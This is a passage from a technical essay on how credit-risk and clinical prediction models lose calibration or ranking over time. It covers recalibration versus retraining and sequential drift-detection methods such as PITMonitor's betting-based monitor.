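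A bank cannot tell from its records which borrowers on payment holidays would otherwise have defaulted, but it can set limits on the total number of defaults. Suppose the bank records 275 defaults and another 600 borrowers are on payment holidays. Without the holidays, there would have been between 275 and 875 defaults. The predicted 550 is well inside that range, so the bank cannot use that year's data to test the model's calibration. It can narrow the range later by following those 600 borrowers as a separate group once their payments resume.

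Pandemic relief also affects future models, because credit files from 2020 and 2021 contain fewer missed payments than they would have without it. Scores based on those files make some struggling borrowers look safe, and a model trained on those years may estimate that losing a job hardly raises the risk of default.

Supervisors' evidence on model performance is less precise. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The Bank thought this was probably because large movements in unemployment and mortgage relief meant that models needed recalibration. That explanation suggests a loss of calibration more than a loss of ranking quality, but the survey figure covers machine-learning models for all purposes and does not separate the two kinds of loss. The survey also took place five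 months into the pandemic, before anyone could know the one-year outcome of a loan made during it.

### An audit with rules fixed in advance

After a crisis, analysts can easily pick whichever measure supports the explanation they favour. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by fixing their tests, thresholds and interpretations before looking at the results. "Proxy-labeled" means that a recorded default stands in for the borrower's creditworthiness, which nobody observes directly.

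Researchers trained three types of model on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% for the 2013 loans to 23.3% for the 2016 loans. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted loans into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averaged the gap between each group's predicted and observed default rates.

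| Check | Threshold fixed in advance | Result on 2016 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC since 2013 | Stable if below 0.02 | None; AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.017 |
| Gain in AUC from training on 2016 loans instead | Small if below 0.02, large from 0.05 | 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Calibration error | Poor if above 0.05 | 0.071 to 0.081 |
| Calibration error after recalibration | Mostly repaired if at least halved and no more than 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.029 |
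| Change in how single inputs relate to default, as a multiple of random variation | Low up to 2, high from 3 | 2.5 for numerical inputs, 1.4 for categories |

The recalibration adds one constant to every predicted log-odds so that the average PD matches the 2016 default rate. It removed between 64% and 93% of the error, which makes sense because the default rate had risen by 7.7 percentage points, about the size of the error. Under the rules fixed in advance, the main risk was a change in the base rate that affected calibration, not a failure of ranking. The team suggests looking for a usable recalibration before retraining, but did not test whether that is the better decision. Their correction used the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when it made the loans.

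To test how large a change had to be for the audit to detect it, the researchers altered some of the 2016 outcomes according to a rule based on debt and credit scores. The audit was meant to flag a change if training on the altered data raised the AUC by at least 0.05 more than training on the real data did. Altering 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of outcomes produced average extra gains of 0.006, 0.021 and 0.055. At the highest level, only the random forests, one of the three model types, clearly passed the threshold, and the average with equal weight for each type was 0.048, just below it. The audit could therefore have missed a change in ranking that affected one outcome in twenty, so "intact" means only that it found no large change.

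The rise in defaults may not be entirely real either. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when the data was collected. A default can end a loan years before its last payment is due, so the data may overstate the default rate in recent years, though early repayments have the opposite effect. The file contains neither the length of each loan nor the date of collection, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real increase in risk. If leaving out those loans caused much of the rise, recalibrating to 23.3% would make the PDs too high for new borrowers.

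### Recalibrating, retraining or waiting for a trigger

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for maintaining a credit model. They used the same public LendingClub dataset as the audit, so their results do not independently confirm its findings. They trained the initial model on loans made before 2010 and tested each policy on the loans of every year from 2010 to 2018. They weighted each recalibration as 1 unit and each retraining as 5.

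| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Average Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 45 |
| Act on a trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 12 |

As expected, yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error and left the ranking almost unchanged, while yearly retraining improved both (first three rows). The trigger policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, but its calibration error stayed close to that of the untouched model.

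The comparison favours the trigger because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using results from the same years on which they tested it, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. They tried 69 settings, which produced 23 different sequences of actions, and picked one with small year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. Another setting, with one fewer recalibration, had a lower average calibration error of 0.026, so the chosen setting was steadier but less well calibrated on average.

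The total cost of 12 does not match the stated unit costs either, since one retraining and two recalibrations should add up to 7. Counting 5 for training the first model would explain the difference, but the policy of leaving the model alone also needed a first model and has a cost of 0. The text also gives three slightly different pairs of values for the trigger's drift thresholds. All four policies depend on lenders knowing each year's outcomes in time to act before the next year, although LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years.

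The benefit of retraining may be specific to this case. LendingClub's records begin in 2007, so the first model was trained on few loans, and later models may have improved mainly because they had more data. In the audit, where the older model already had 134,804 loans, training on newer loans raised the AUC by at most 0.016, compared with 0.053 here.

The trigger also has a flaw that better thresholds would not fix. It does nothing, however poor the AUC or calibration error, unless borrowers' characteristics have moved far from those of the previous three years. Like the PSI, it would therefore miss default rates that doubled or flattened while borrowers' characteristics stayed similar, and it would retrain the model after a large but harmless change in the mix of borrowers.

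## Hospital risk models that kept their ranking and lost their calibration

In two well-documented hospital cases, as fewer patients came to harm over the years, the models predicted too many bad outcomes, but their ranking of patients barely changed. The models in the mortgage crisis had the opposite error, predicting too few defaults as defaults rose.

### Kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals

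Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that some patients develop in hospital. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied how models that predict it perform over time. They fitted seven types of model to 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then applied them unchanged to admissions up to 2012.

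According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the models' AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, although patients were getting older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. By the end, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by 24%. The researchers tested the models on past records, so doctors acting on the predictions cannot explain the fall.

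*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also covers models for death within 30 days of admission. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks lost less calibration than most of the regressions. But one logistic regression for deaths, with an L2 penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, kept its calibration about as well as the random forest. A hospital may therefore not need machine learning to get a steadier model.

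The thesis links the drift to several causes. Overprediction grew in all the models as events became rarer. Among the models predicting death, the random forest, neural network and penalised regression were less sensitive to changes in case mix. Among the kidney models, calibration diverged between model types when the relationship between the predictors and the injury changed. Davis concludes that regressions need more frequent checks than machine-learning models. The 2017 paper recommends updating a model when its calibration is deteriorating quickly, not just on a fixed schedule once or twice a year.

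### EuroSCORE and the fall in deaths after heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its developers built the first version in 1999 on 14,781 patients from eight European countries, and a logistic version followed in 2003 (*Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* gives the history). A later study compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Van Calster and colleagues report these figures:

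| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed / predicted deaths | 0.73 | 0.37 |

EuroSCORE's AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no systematic decline. Some researchers call a model validated if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a practice that Van Calster and colleagues say has no scientific basis. EuroSCORE would have met the 0.7 threshold throughout, even when it predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred.

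The gap between predicted and actual death rates widened because predictions rose while deaths fell. Predictions rose because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The two trends may be connected, because better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients. A check on the inputs would have shown that patients were getting riskier, even though their death rate was falling.

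Auditors who compare hospitals' deaths with an outdated score's predictions can also miss a bad hospital. At the end of the period, a hospital with typical patients and twice the average death rate would have lost 5.6% of its patients, about a quarter below the 7.6% that EuroSCORE predicted.

The logistic EuroSCORE continued to overpredict deaths after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. For patients aged 70 to 79, the average logistic EuroSCORE rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. For those aged 80 and over, it rose from 14.2% to 15.0% while deaths fell from 8.9% to 4.4%.

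EuroSCORE II, a replacement based on 22,381 patients from 43 countries, came out in 2012. An analysis of 22 studies put its AUC at 0.792, so it was probably no better at ranking patients than the original. Its predicted level of risk was more up to date, but does not suit every hospital. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* tested it at a Latin American heart centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted that 2.9% of coronary bypass patients there would die, but 6.1% did. The original additive score came much closer, with 1.28 observed deaths for each predicted death and a confidence interval that just included 1.

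### A change in level or a change in the predictors' weights

Two numbers describe the simplest ways for a risk model to lose calibration:

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here a is the calibration intercept, which should be 0, and b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. If b is 1 but a is negative, the model overestimates everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If b is not 1, the weights on the predictors may no longer fit.

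Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, used these numbers in a study of 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive-care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, between 2010 and 2020. They sorted the admissions by date and divided them into five equal groups. They fitted a model with 37 characteristics to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

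The AUCs in the four tests were 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, and the calibration slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last test, the calibration intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die when 40.5% did. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, where the log-odds are 0, that intercept implies an actual risk of about 45%. Liberski and colleagues conclude that the overall risk level had drifted but the weighting of the predictors had not.

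The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A slope near 1 shows that the predictions as a whole have about the right spread, but individual weights can change and offset each other. The unadjusted odds ratio for death after a cardiac arrest rose from 2.58 in the first group to 4.00 in the last, while the ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46. Some of these changes occurred because the participating units changed, with their number dropping from 29 to 15. But even in the model with all 37 characteristics, the effects of 15 differed significantly between periods. The model in the last test was also trained on data up to November 2016, so the study does not show how a model from 2010 would have performed by 2020.

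In other cases, a model ranks patients about as well as before, but its calibration slope is clearly wrong. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest built to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. Its AUC was 0.896 on test patients from the hospital where it was built and 0.892 at a second hospital, where the slope was only 0.304. With that slope, if the predicted odds for two patients differ by a factor of 100, their real odds differ by a factor of about 4. The second hospital had only 18 events, so the exact slope is uncertain, but an error in the overall level of predicted risk would not by itself produce a slope this low.

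*Validation is not enough* (2026) found that calibration slopes and intercepts drifted substantially in clinical systems already in use, while the AUC stayed acceptable for long periods. Missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in the patients were, and often preceded it. Missing inputs are easy to count, and hospitals can do so without waiting for outcomes, so counting them gives an early warning that comparing patients' ages and diagnoses would not.

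### Models that lost their ranking

Ranking quality can also decline. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on data from clinical trials. The median AUC was 0.76 in the models' own development data and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for the narrower case mix in the trials raised the median to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the fall. The rest, from 0.76 to 0.68, was a real loss of ranking quality that changing the intercept or slope could not repair.

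A model may also rank well for reasons that have little to do with the disease. In another of their examples, researchers trained a neural network to find hip fractures on X-rays, and its AUC was 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's ability to rank patients had come from how the hospital handled them, so it could disappear if the hospital bought new scanners or changed how it ordered X-rays.

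These failures appeared in new patients or under a stricter test, but ranking can also decline over time at the same hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, and then their AUC and other measures gradually got worse. Van Calster and colleagues judge that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking, which is a good reason to check calibration first while still monitoring the AUC.

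### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Once doctors use a model, it can change the outcomes it predicts. If they treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never happen. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* raises the concern that using T-MACS, an algorithm for diagnosing heart attacks early, alters both the mix of patients and the relationship between the predictors and the outcome.

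Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients with the same risks as the loans at launch: 5,000 at 2%, 3,000 at 5% and 2,000 at 15%. The model gives each patient's exact risk without treatment, and staff treat everyone in the 15% group.

| | No treatment | Treatment prevents 60% of events | Treatment prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in low, middle and high-risk groups | 100, 150, 300 | 100, 150, 120 | 100, 150, 60 |
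| Observed / predicted | 550 / 550 | 370 / 550 | 310 / 550 |
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.628 | 0.572 |

As treatment prevents more events, the model looks worse on both calibration and ranking. Retraining it on these records could harm patients. If treatment prevents 80% of events, only 3% of the high-risk group have one, compared with 5% of the middle group. A model fitted to those figures would rank the high-risk patients as safer than the middle group. If staff then stopped treating the high-risk patients, the 240 events that treatment had been preventing would occur.

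Better record-keeping can cause a similar problem. Van Calster and colleagues point out that staff may measure a model's inputs more carefully once they rely on the model. That is good for patients, but the model learned its weights from the earlier, less careful measurements.

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without treatment is to withhold the model's alert for a random sample of flagged patients. If the hospital withheld alerts for 10% of the high-risk group, it would follow 200 patients and expect 30 events at the predicted rate of 15%. Chance could move the observed rate by up to about 5 percentage points either way, so the test would detect only large errors. It also assumes that staff treat these patients as they would have before the model existed, which may not be true if they have learned from past alerts whom to worry about. If the treatment prevents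 80% of events, about 24 of those 30 patients would suffer harm that the hospital could have prevented. That is hard to justify unless there is real doubt about the treatment's benefit.

Another method uses the flagged patients whom staff chose not to treat. Suppose half of a high-risk group of 2,000 are sicker, with a 20% risk, and staff treat 90% of them. The other half have a 10% risk, and staff treat 50% of them. This leaves 100 sicker patients untreated, with 20 events, and 500 others, with 50 events, so the overall rate among untreated patients is 11.7%. To correct this, the analyst weights each untreated patient by one divided by the chance of going untreated, so each sicker patient counts as ten and each of the others as two. The rate becomes (200 + 100) / 2,000, which is the correct 15%.

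This works only if the records contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If doctors judged how sick patients were by looking at them and didn't record those judgments, the analyst could not calculate the weights and would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk. The method also requires some untreated patients of every kind, so it fails if staff treat all of the sickest.

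A hospital can instead take the treatment effect from a clinical trial. If treatment prevented 60% of events in the trial, the hospital should expect 120 events in the high-risk group and can compare this with the number it records. This assumes that the treatment works as well on the ward as it did in the trial. If the hospital records only 60 events, it cannot tell from that number whether the treatment worked better than expected or the patients' untreated risk was below 15%.

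### Four remedies and a test for choosing among them

If the underlying risk really has changed, there are four main ways to update a model. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

| Remedy | What it changes | Can it restore ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Moves every predicted log-odds by the same amount | No |
| New intercept and slope | Also widens or narrows the spread of the predictions | No |
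| Refit | Estimates a new weight for each predictor | Yes, if the predictors are still informative |
| New model | Changes the predictors or the type of model | Yes, and it can use new information |

The first two are forms of recalibration, so they leave the AUC unchanged as long as the slope is positive. For EuroSCORE at the end of the British and Irish study, a new intercept would lower each patient's log-odds by about 1.05, roughly the difference between the log-odds of 7.6% and 2.8%. A stated risk of 20% would become about 8%.

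When default rates flatten in the loan example, a new intercept and slope would change the PDs from 2%, 5% and 15% to 4%, 5.6% and 8.5%. Those are close to the true rates of 4%, 6% and 8.5%, so the bank could set fair prices again, but the AUC would still be 0.587.

A new intercept is a single number, and when events are rare, about 100 events are enough to estimate the odds to within roughly 20%. A full refit has to estimate every weight from the same events. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that hospitals seldom choose a full refit first, because a model fitted only to a small new sample may overfit it, and the old data go to waste. But if a model is refitted to five years of data in which the event rate changed steadily, it will match the middle of that period and be two and a half years behind when it goes into use (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues,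 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*). As a compromise for survival models, they describe estimating the weights from all the data and then setting the baseline risk using only recent patients.

A hospital can choose among the remedies with a closed test, which Jenkins and colleagues credit to Vergouwe and colleagues. The analyst refits the model to the new data and tests whether it fits significantly better than the original. If it does not, the hospital keeps the original. If it does, the analyst compares the refitted model with the original given a new intercept, and then with the original given a new intercept and slope. The hospital adopts the first of these that does not fit significantly worse than the refitted model, or the refitted model if both do.

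*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied this test to a model with quarterly updates. The table shows how often the test selected each option, by the amount of data used.

| Data used | No update | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latest 2 quarters | 16 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest 4 quarters | 16 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
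| Latest 8 quarters | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Every updating strategy did better than leaving the model alone, but neither the closed test nor constant refitting ever beat simple recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it. This makes sense for a model whose predictions are mainly too high or too low overall, but it doesn't support recalibrating a model that has lost its ranking.

Updating can also make a good model worse. In simulations from *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate stayed constant, the updated models had worse calibration intercepts and slopes than the model without updates, because each update followed chance variation in the new data. When the event rate drifted, all the methods had the same average ranking quality, but the intercept of the model without updates moved further from 0 each time.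 A hospital therefore needs evidence of drift before it updates.

### A detector that chooses its own data

*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020) describes a detector that provides this evidence and also suggests which data to use for the update. It keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it after each patient's outcome, using online gradient descent. In a simple version, the curve has an intercept and a slope, and each outcome changes them by

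change in intercept = η(y − c)

change in slope = η(y − c)x

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, c is the curve's current estimate for that patient, x is the log-odds of the model's prediction and η is a small step size. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk, the curve agrees, and η is 0.01. If the event does not happen, the curve at 20% falls by about 0.1 percentage points. If it does happen, the curve rises by about 0.4 points. As long as one such patient in five has the event, the movements cancel out on average and the curve stays where it is. If events become rarer, it drifts downwards.

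Each patient's calibration error is the distance between the curve and the model's prediction. The detector keeps these errors in a window of recent patients, tries different points for splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and checks whether the error is clearly larger in the newer part. For example, if a window of 5,000 patients has an average error of 1 percentage point for the first 4,000 and 3 points for the last 1,000, the detector raises an alarm, drops the first 4,000 and keeps the last 1,000 as data for the update. While calibration is stable, the window grows, which makes small changes easier to detect.

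The adaptive window avoids having to fix the amount of data in advance. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients for its COVID-19 model, as a compromise between having enough data and keeping up with a changing epidemic. If conditions had changed 1,000 patients ago, a fixed window of that size would mix data from before and after the change.

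The detector correctly identified calibration drift in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it returned after an alarm contained mostly patients from after the drift began. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* combines the detector with a test that chooses between recalibrating and refitting any type of model, and selects the simpler option when it performs as well. The detector can't identify drift until outcomes are known, and checking after every patient raises the risk of a false alarm.

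The detector follows the whole curve, so it can also detect some losses of ranking quality, such as the flattening of default rates in the loan example. But if the bank responds to the alarm only by recalibrating, the curve returns to the diagonal and the alarm stops, while the AUC remains at 0.587. Comparing the AUC with its expected value doesn't reveal the problem either, because the expected AUC is now based on the corrected PDs and is also about 0.587. To see that the ranking is still worse than it was, the bank has to keep the launch AUC of 0.726 and calculate the AUC that the original PDs would imply for its current mix of loans.

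## PITMonitor and the problem of checking every day

A detector that checks a hospital's model after every patient has many chances to raise a false alarm, and even monthly checks are too frequent for an ordinary test. If a bank tests a sound model once a month at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If it tests daily at the same level, it should expect 365 × 0.05, or about 18, false alarms a year. Testing many grades at once also raises the chance of a false alarm, but a bank can correct for ten grades because that number is fixed, while daily testing has no set end.

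Daily tests usually share most of their data, for example when each covers the latest 90 days. False alarms then come in runs, but they still occur on an average of 18 days a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports results for a rolling test of this kind on data from language models that grade text. When repeated after every observation at the 5% level, the test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change.

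The obvious correction, sharing the 5% among all the tests, makes real changes hard to detect because it ignores the overlap between successive tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, examine a rule that gives test number i a share of 6/(π²i²), which adds up to 1 over an endless series. Under this rule, the hundredth test would have a significance level of about 0.0003%.

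### Testing by betting

A better remedy treats monitoring as a series of bets against the model. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. The payoff from a $1 bet is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. If the gambler reinvests everything, the payoffs multiply, and the gambler's running balance is an e-process. A large balance is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

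Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often this evidence can mislead. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. To see why, suppose gamblers stop once they reach $20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so their average final wealth is at most $1. If more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1.

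The same argument works for any threshold 1/α, so an analyst can check the total as often as she likes and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below α. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. But according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a conventional design can have more power to detect effects if the analyst fixes the schedule of checks in advance.

### How PITMonitor works

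Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, uses this approach to test whether a model's calibration has changed. The method, PITMonitor, has six steps:

1. Convert each outcome to its probability integral transform (PIT). This is the share of the forecast distribution at or below the outcome, as in the ECB's recommended test of trading-risk forecasts, and it spreads evenly between 0 and 1 when the forecasts are right. For a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, an outcome of 22 has a PIT of 0.84.
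2. Find the rank R of the new PIT among all t values so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and earlier ranks give no information about the next one, a property that *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also relies on.
3. Turn the rank into a p-value, p = (R − 1 + V)/t, where V is a random number between 0 and 1. With no change, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if the model was badly calibrated from the start.
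4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B equal bins and bet more on the bins where earlier p-values fell. The payoff is e = B × (count in the new p-value's bin) / (total count). Every bin starts with a count of 1.
5. Multiply the payoffs from a given start date onwards. A change makes some bins more common than others, so the product tends to grow.
6. Since nobody knows when a change will come, divide the initial $1 among all possible start dates, with 1/(τ(τ + 1)) for a start at observation τ. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

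The last two steps need only one line of calculation, because the total M follows

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1/(t(t + 1)))

starting from M_0 = 0. The next table shows an invented run with two bins, one for p-values below 0.5 and one for the rest.

| t | PIT | Rank | V | p-value | Counts before the bet (low, high) | Payoff e | Total M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
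| 2 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2, 3 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 2, 4 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 2, 5 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The second bet loses money because the only earlier p-value was low and the new one is high. After that, each high p-value makes the next bet on the high bin larger. If the next six p-values are also high, the total reaches 14.8 at the eleventh observation and 25.1 at the twelfth, which triggers the alarm.

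### The test on 10,000 streams

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a standard benchmark of artificial data. A neural network that was well calibrated at the start forecast a normal distribution for each outcome. Each of 10,000 streams had 2,500 points before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual (over 500 points) or local (affecting only some inputs at first, then spreading in stages). Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from the software library river.

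| Detector | False alarm before the change | Detected (abrupt / gradual / local) | Mean delay in points (abrupt / gradual / local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2 / 96.2 / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1 / 99.1 / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0 / 94.0 / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8 / 90.0 / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4 / 9.4 / 9.4% | 15 / 46 / 586 |
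| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7 / 8.7 / 1.6% | 344 / 562 / 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9 / 2.8 / 2.8% | 16 / 172 / 656 |
| PageHinkley | 99.6% | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4% | 1 / 6 / 70 |

PITMonitor's detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, so it detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The delays are therefore more informative than the detection rate. Under local drift, the alarm came, on average, after more than three quarters of the post-change points had passed.

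ADWIN, which uses an adaptive window like the hospital detector, did better on every measure. But it limits false alarms only within a single window, so they can accumulate as the stream gets longer. If they continued at 0.9% per 2,500 points, the total would reach 5% after about 14,000 points, or 39 years at one observation a day. PITMonitor's guarantee matters more for a system that scores thousands of cases a day.

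The results for the other competing methods are less informative because Farran ran them all with default settings, and four of them received only a yes/no signal of whether the model's error was above its usual median. With tuning, some would probably raise far fewer false alarms.

After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened by finding the start date after which the p-values look least evenly spread. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 points for abrupt drift and 6.8 for gradual drift, but 1,839 for local drift, where it usually fell at the last and strongest stage.

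### Late alarms and misleading ones

PITMonitor detects a change more slowly after a long stable period. The share of the $1 set aside for bets starting at point 2,501 is so small that it must grow about 125 million times to trigger an alarm on its own. If each bet multiplied the money by 1.3, that would take 72 points, compared with 12 for a gambler who had put the whole $1 on the right date.

The histogram of earlier p-values adds to the delay. Farran derives the average payoff after m stable points and n points since the change. If the stable p-values were evenly spread and the new ones follow a fixed pattern, the average profit per bet is n/(B + m + n) of its eventual level, where B is the number of bins. With 100 bins, the fraction 100 points after the change is 22% if the stable period lasted 250 points and 4% if it lasted 2,500.

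Meanwhile, a change becomes harder to detect as cases accumulate. New PITs stand out when most of the values they are ranked against come from before the change, and that share keeps shrinking. If a model changes after its first 100 cases, then 900 cases later nine tenths of the comparison values come from after the change, and the new PITs look ordinary. PITMonitor may therefore never detect a change that comes soon after launch. Farran suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram. Restarting the entire monitor each year, by contrast, would add a new 5% chance of a false alarm with each restart.

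The guarantee also assumes that, without a change, the PITs are independent draws from one distribution. Recessions break this assumption for loan defaults, and seasons can break it too. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) found that temperature forecasts for the German island of Helgoland were biased from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. PITMonitor could treat that yearly pattern as a series of changes.

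A PITMonitor alarm can mean that the model has become better or worse, so the analyst has to compare the PITs from before and after the change to see which. A model whose PDs have been half the true default rates since launch will not trigger an alarm, as long as the error and the mix of loans stay the same.

PITMonitor needs outcomes, so for one-year PDs it starts a year late. Overlapping forecasts cause a further delay. A bank that issues PDs every month has made many more forecasts by the time it learns how the first group turned out. Arnold and colleagues handle this by splitting the forecasts into series within which they do not overlap. Monthly PDs need 12 series, one for each calendar month, and each series receives only one new group of loans a year. They average the highest totals that the 12 series have reached and multiply the alarm threshold by e × ln 12, which raises it from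 20 to about 135.

### What yes/no outcomes require

Farran's experiment used continuous outcomes, but a loan either defaults or does not. If a bank applied the PIT formula directly, every sound loan with a PD of 5% would have the same value, 0.95, and every default would have a value of 1. Arnold and colleagues use a definition that gives a loan with a PD of 5% a random value between 0 and 0.95 if it is sound, and between 0.95 and 1 if it defaults. If 5% of such loans default, the values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

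For the loan book with PDs of 2%, 5% and 15%, the shares of PITs in each range would be:

| PIT | All PDs right | Default rates double | Default rates flatten | Most loans in middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | 85% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 85% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 10% | 11.7% | 9.0% | 10% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Above 0.98 | 2% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2% |

A calibration monitor can therefore detect the loss of ranking quality when default rates flatten, and it does not react to the harmless move into the middle grade. But the evidence of flattening is weak and depends on narrow bins. With ten equal bins, the top one would hold 10.3% of the values instead of 10%.

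If s is a range's new share of PITs and s₀ its old share, the best possible bet increases the gambler's log-wealth by an average of Σ s ln(s/s₀) per loan, summed over the ranges. The log-wealth needs to grow by ln 20 in total, which takes about 220 loans when default rates double and about 1,200 when they flatten. PITMonitor would need more loans because it has to estimate the new pattern as the data arrive.

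Betting directly on defaults is more efficient and needs no random numbers. Suppose a loan has a PD of 2% and the gambler believes the true risk is 4%. The bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.04/0.02 = 2 if the loan defaults and by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98 if it does not. The multiplier averages 1 if the PD is right. With the best bet for each grade, the gambler would need about 120 loans to detect the doubling and about 370 to detect the flattening. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) describes a calibration test for yes/no outcomes that combines e-values with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the predicted risk rises.

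A model that gave every borrower a PD of 5.5%, the base rate, would pass all of these tests. Its PITs would be evenly spread, but its AUC would be 0.5. Like the hospital detector, the tests would also fail to detect a loss of ranking quality once someone had recalibrated the PDs.

### Testing for miscalibration from the start

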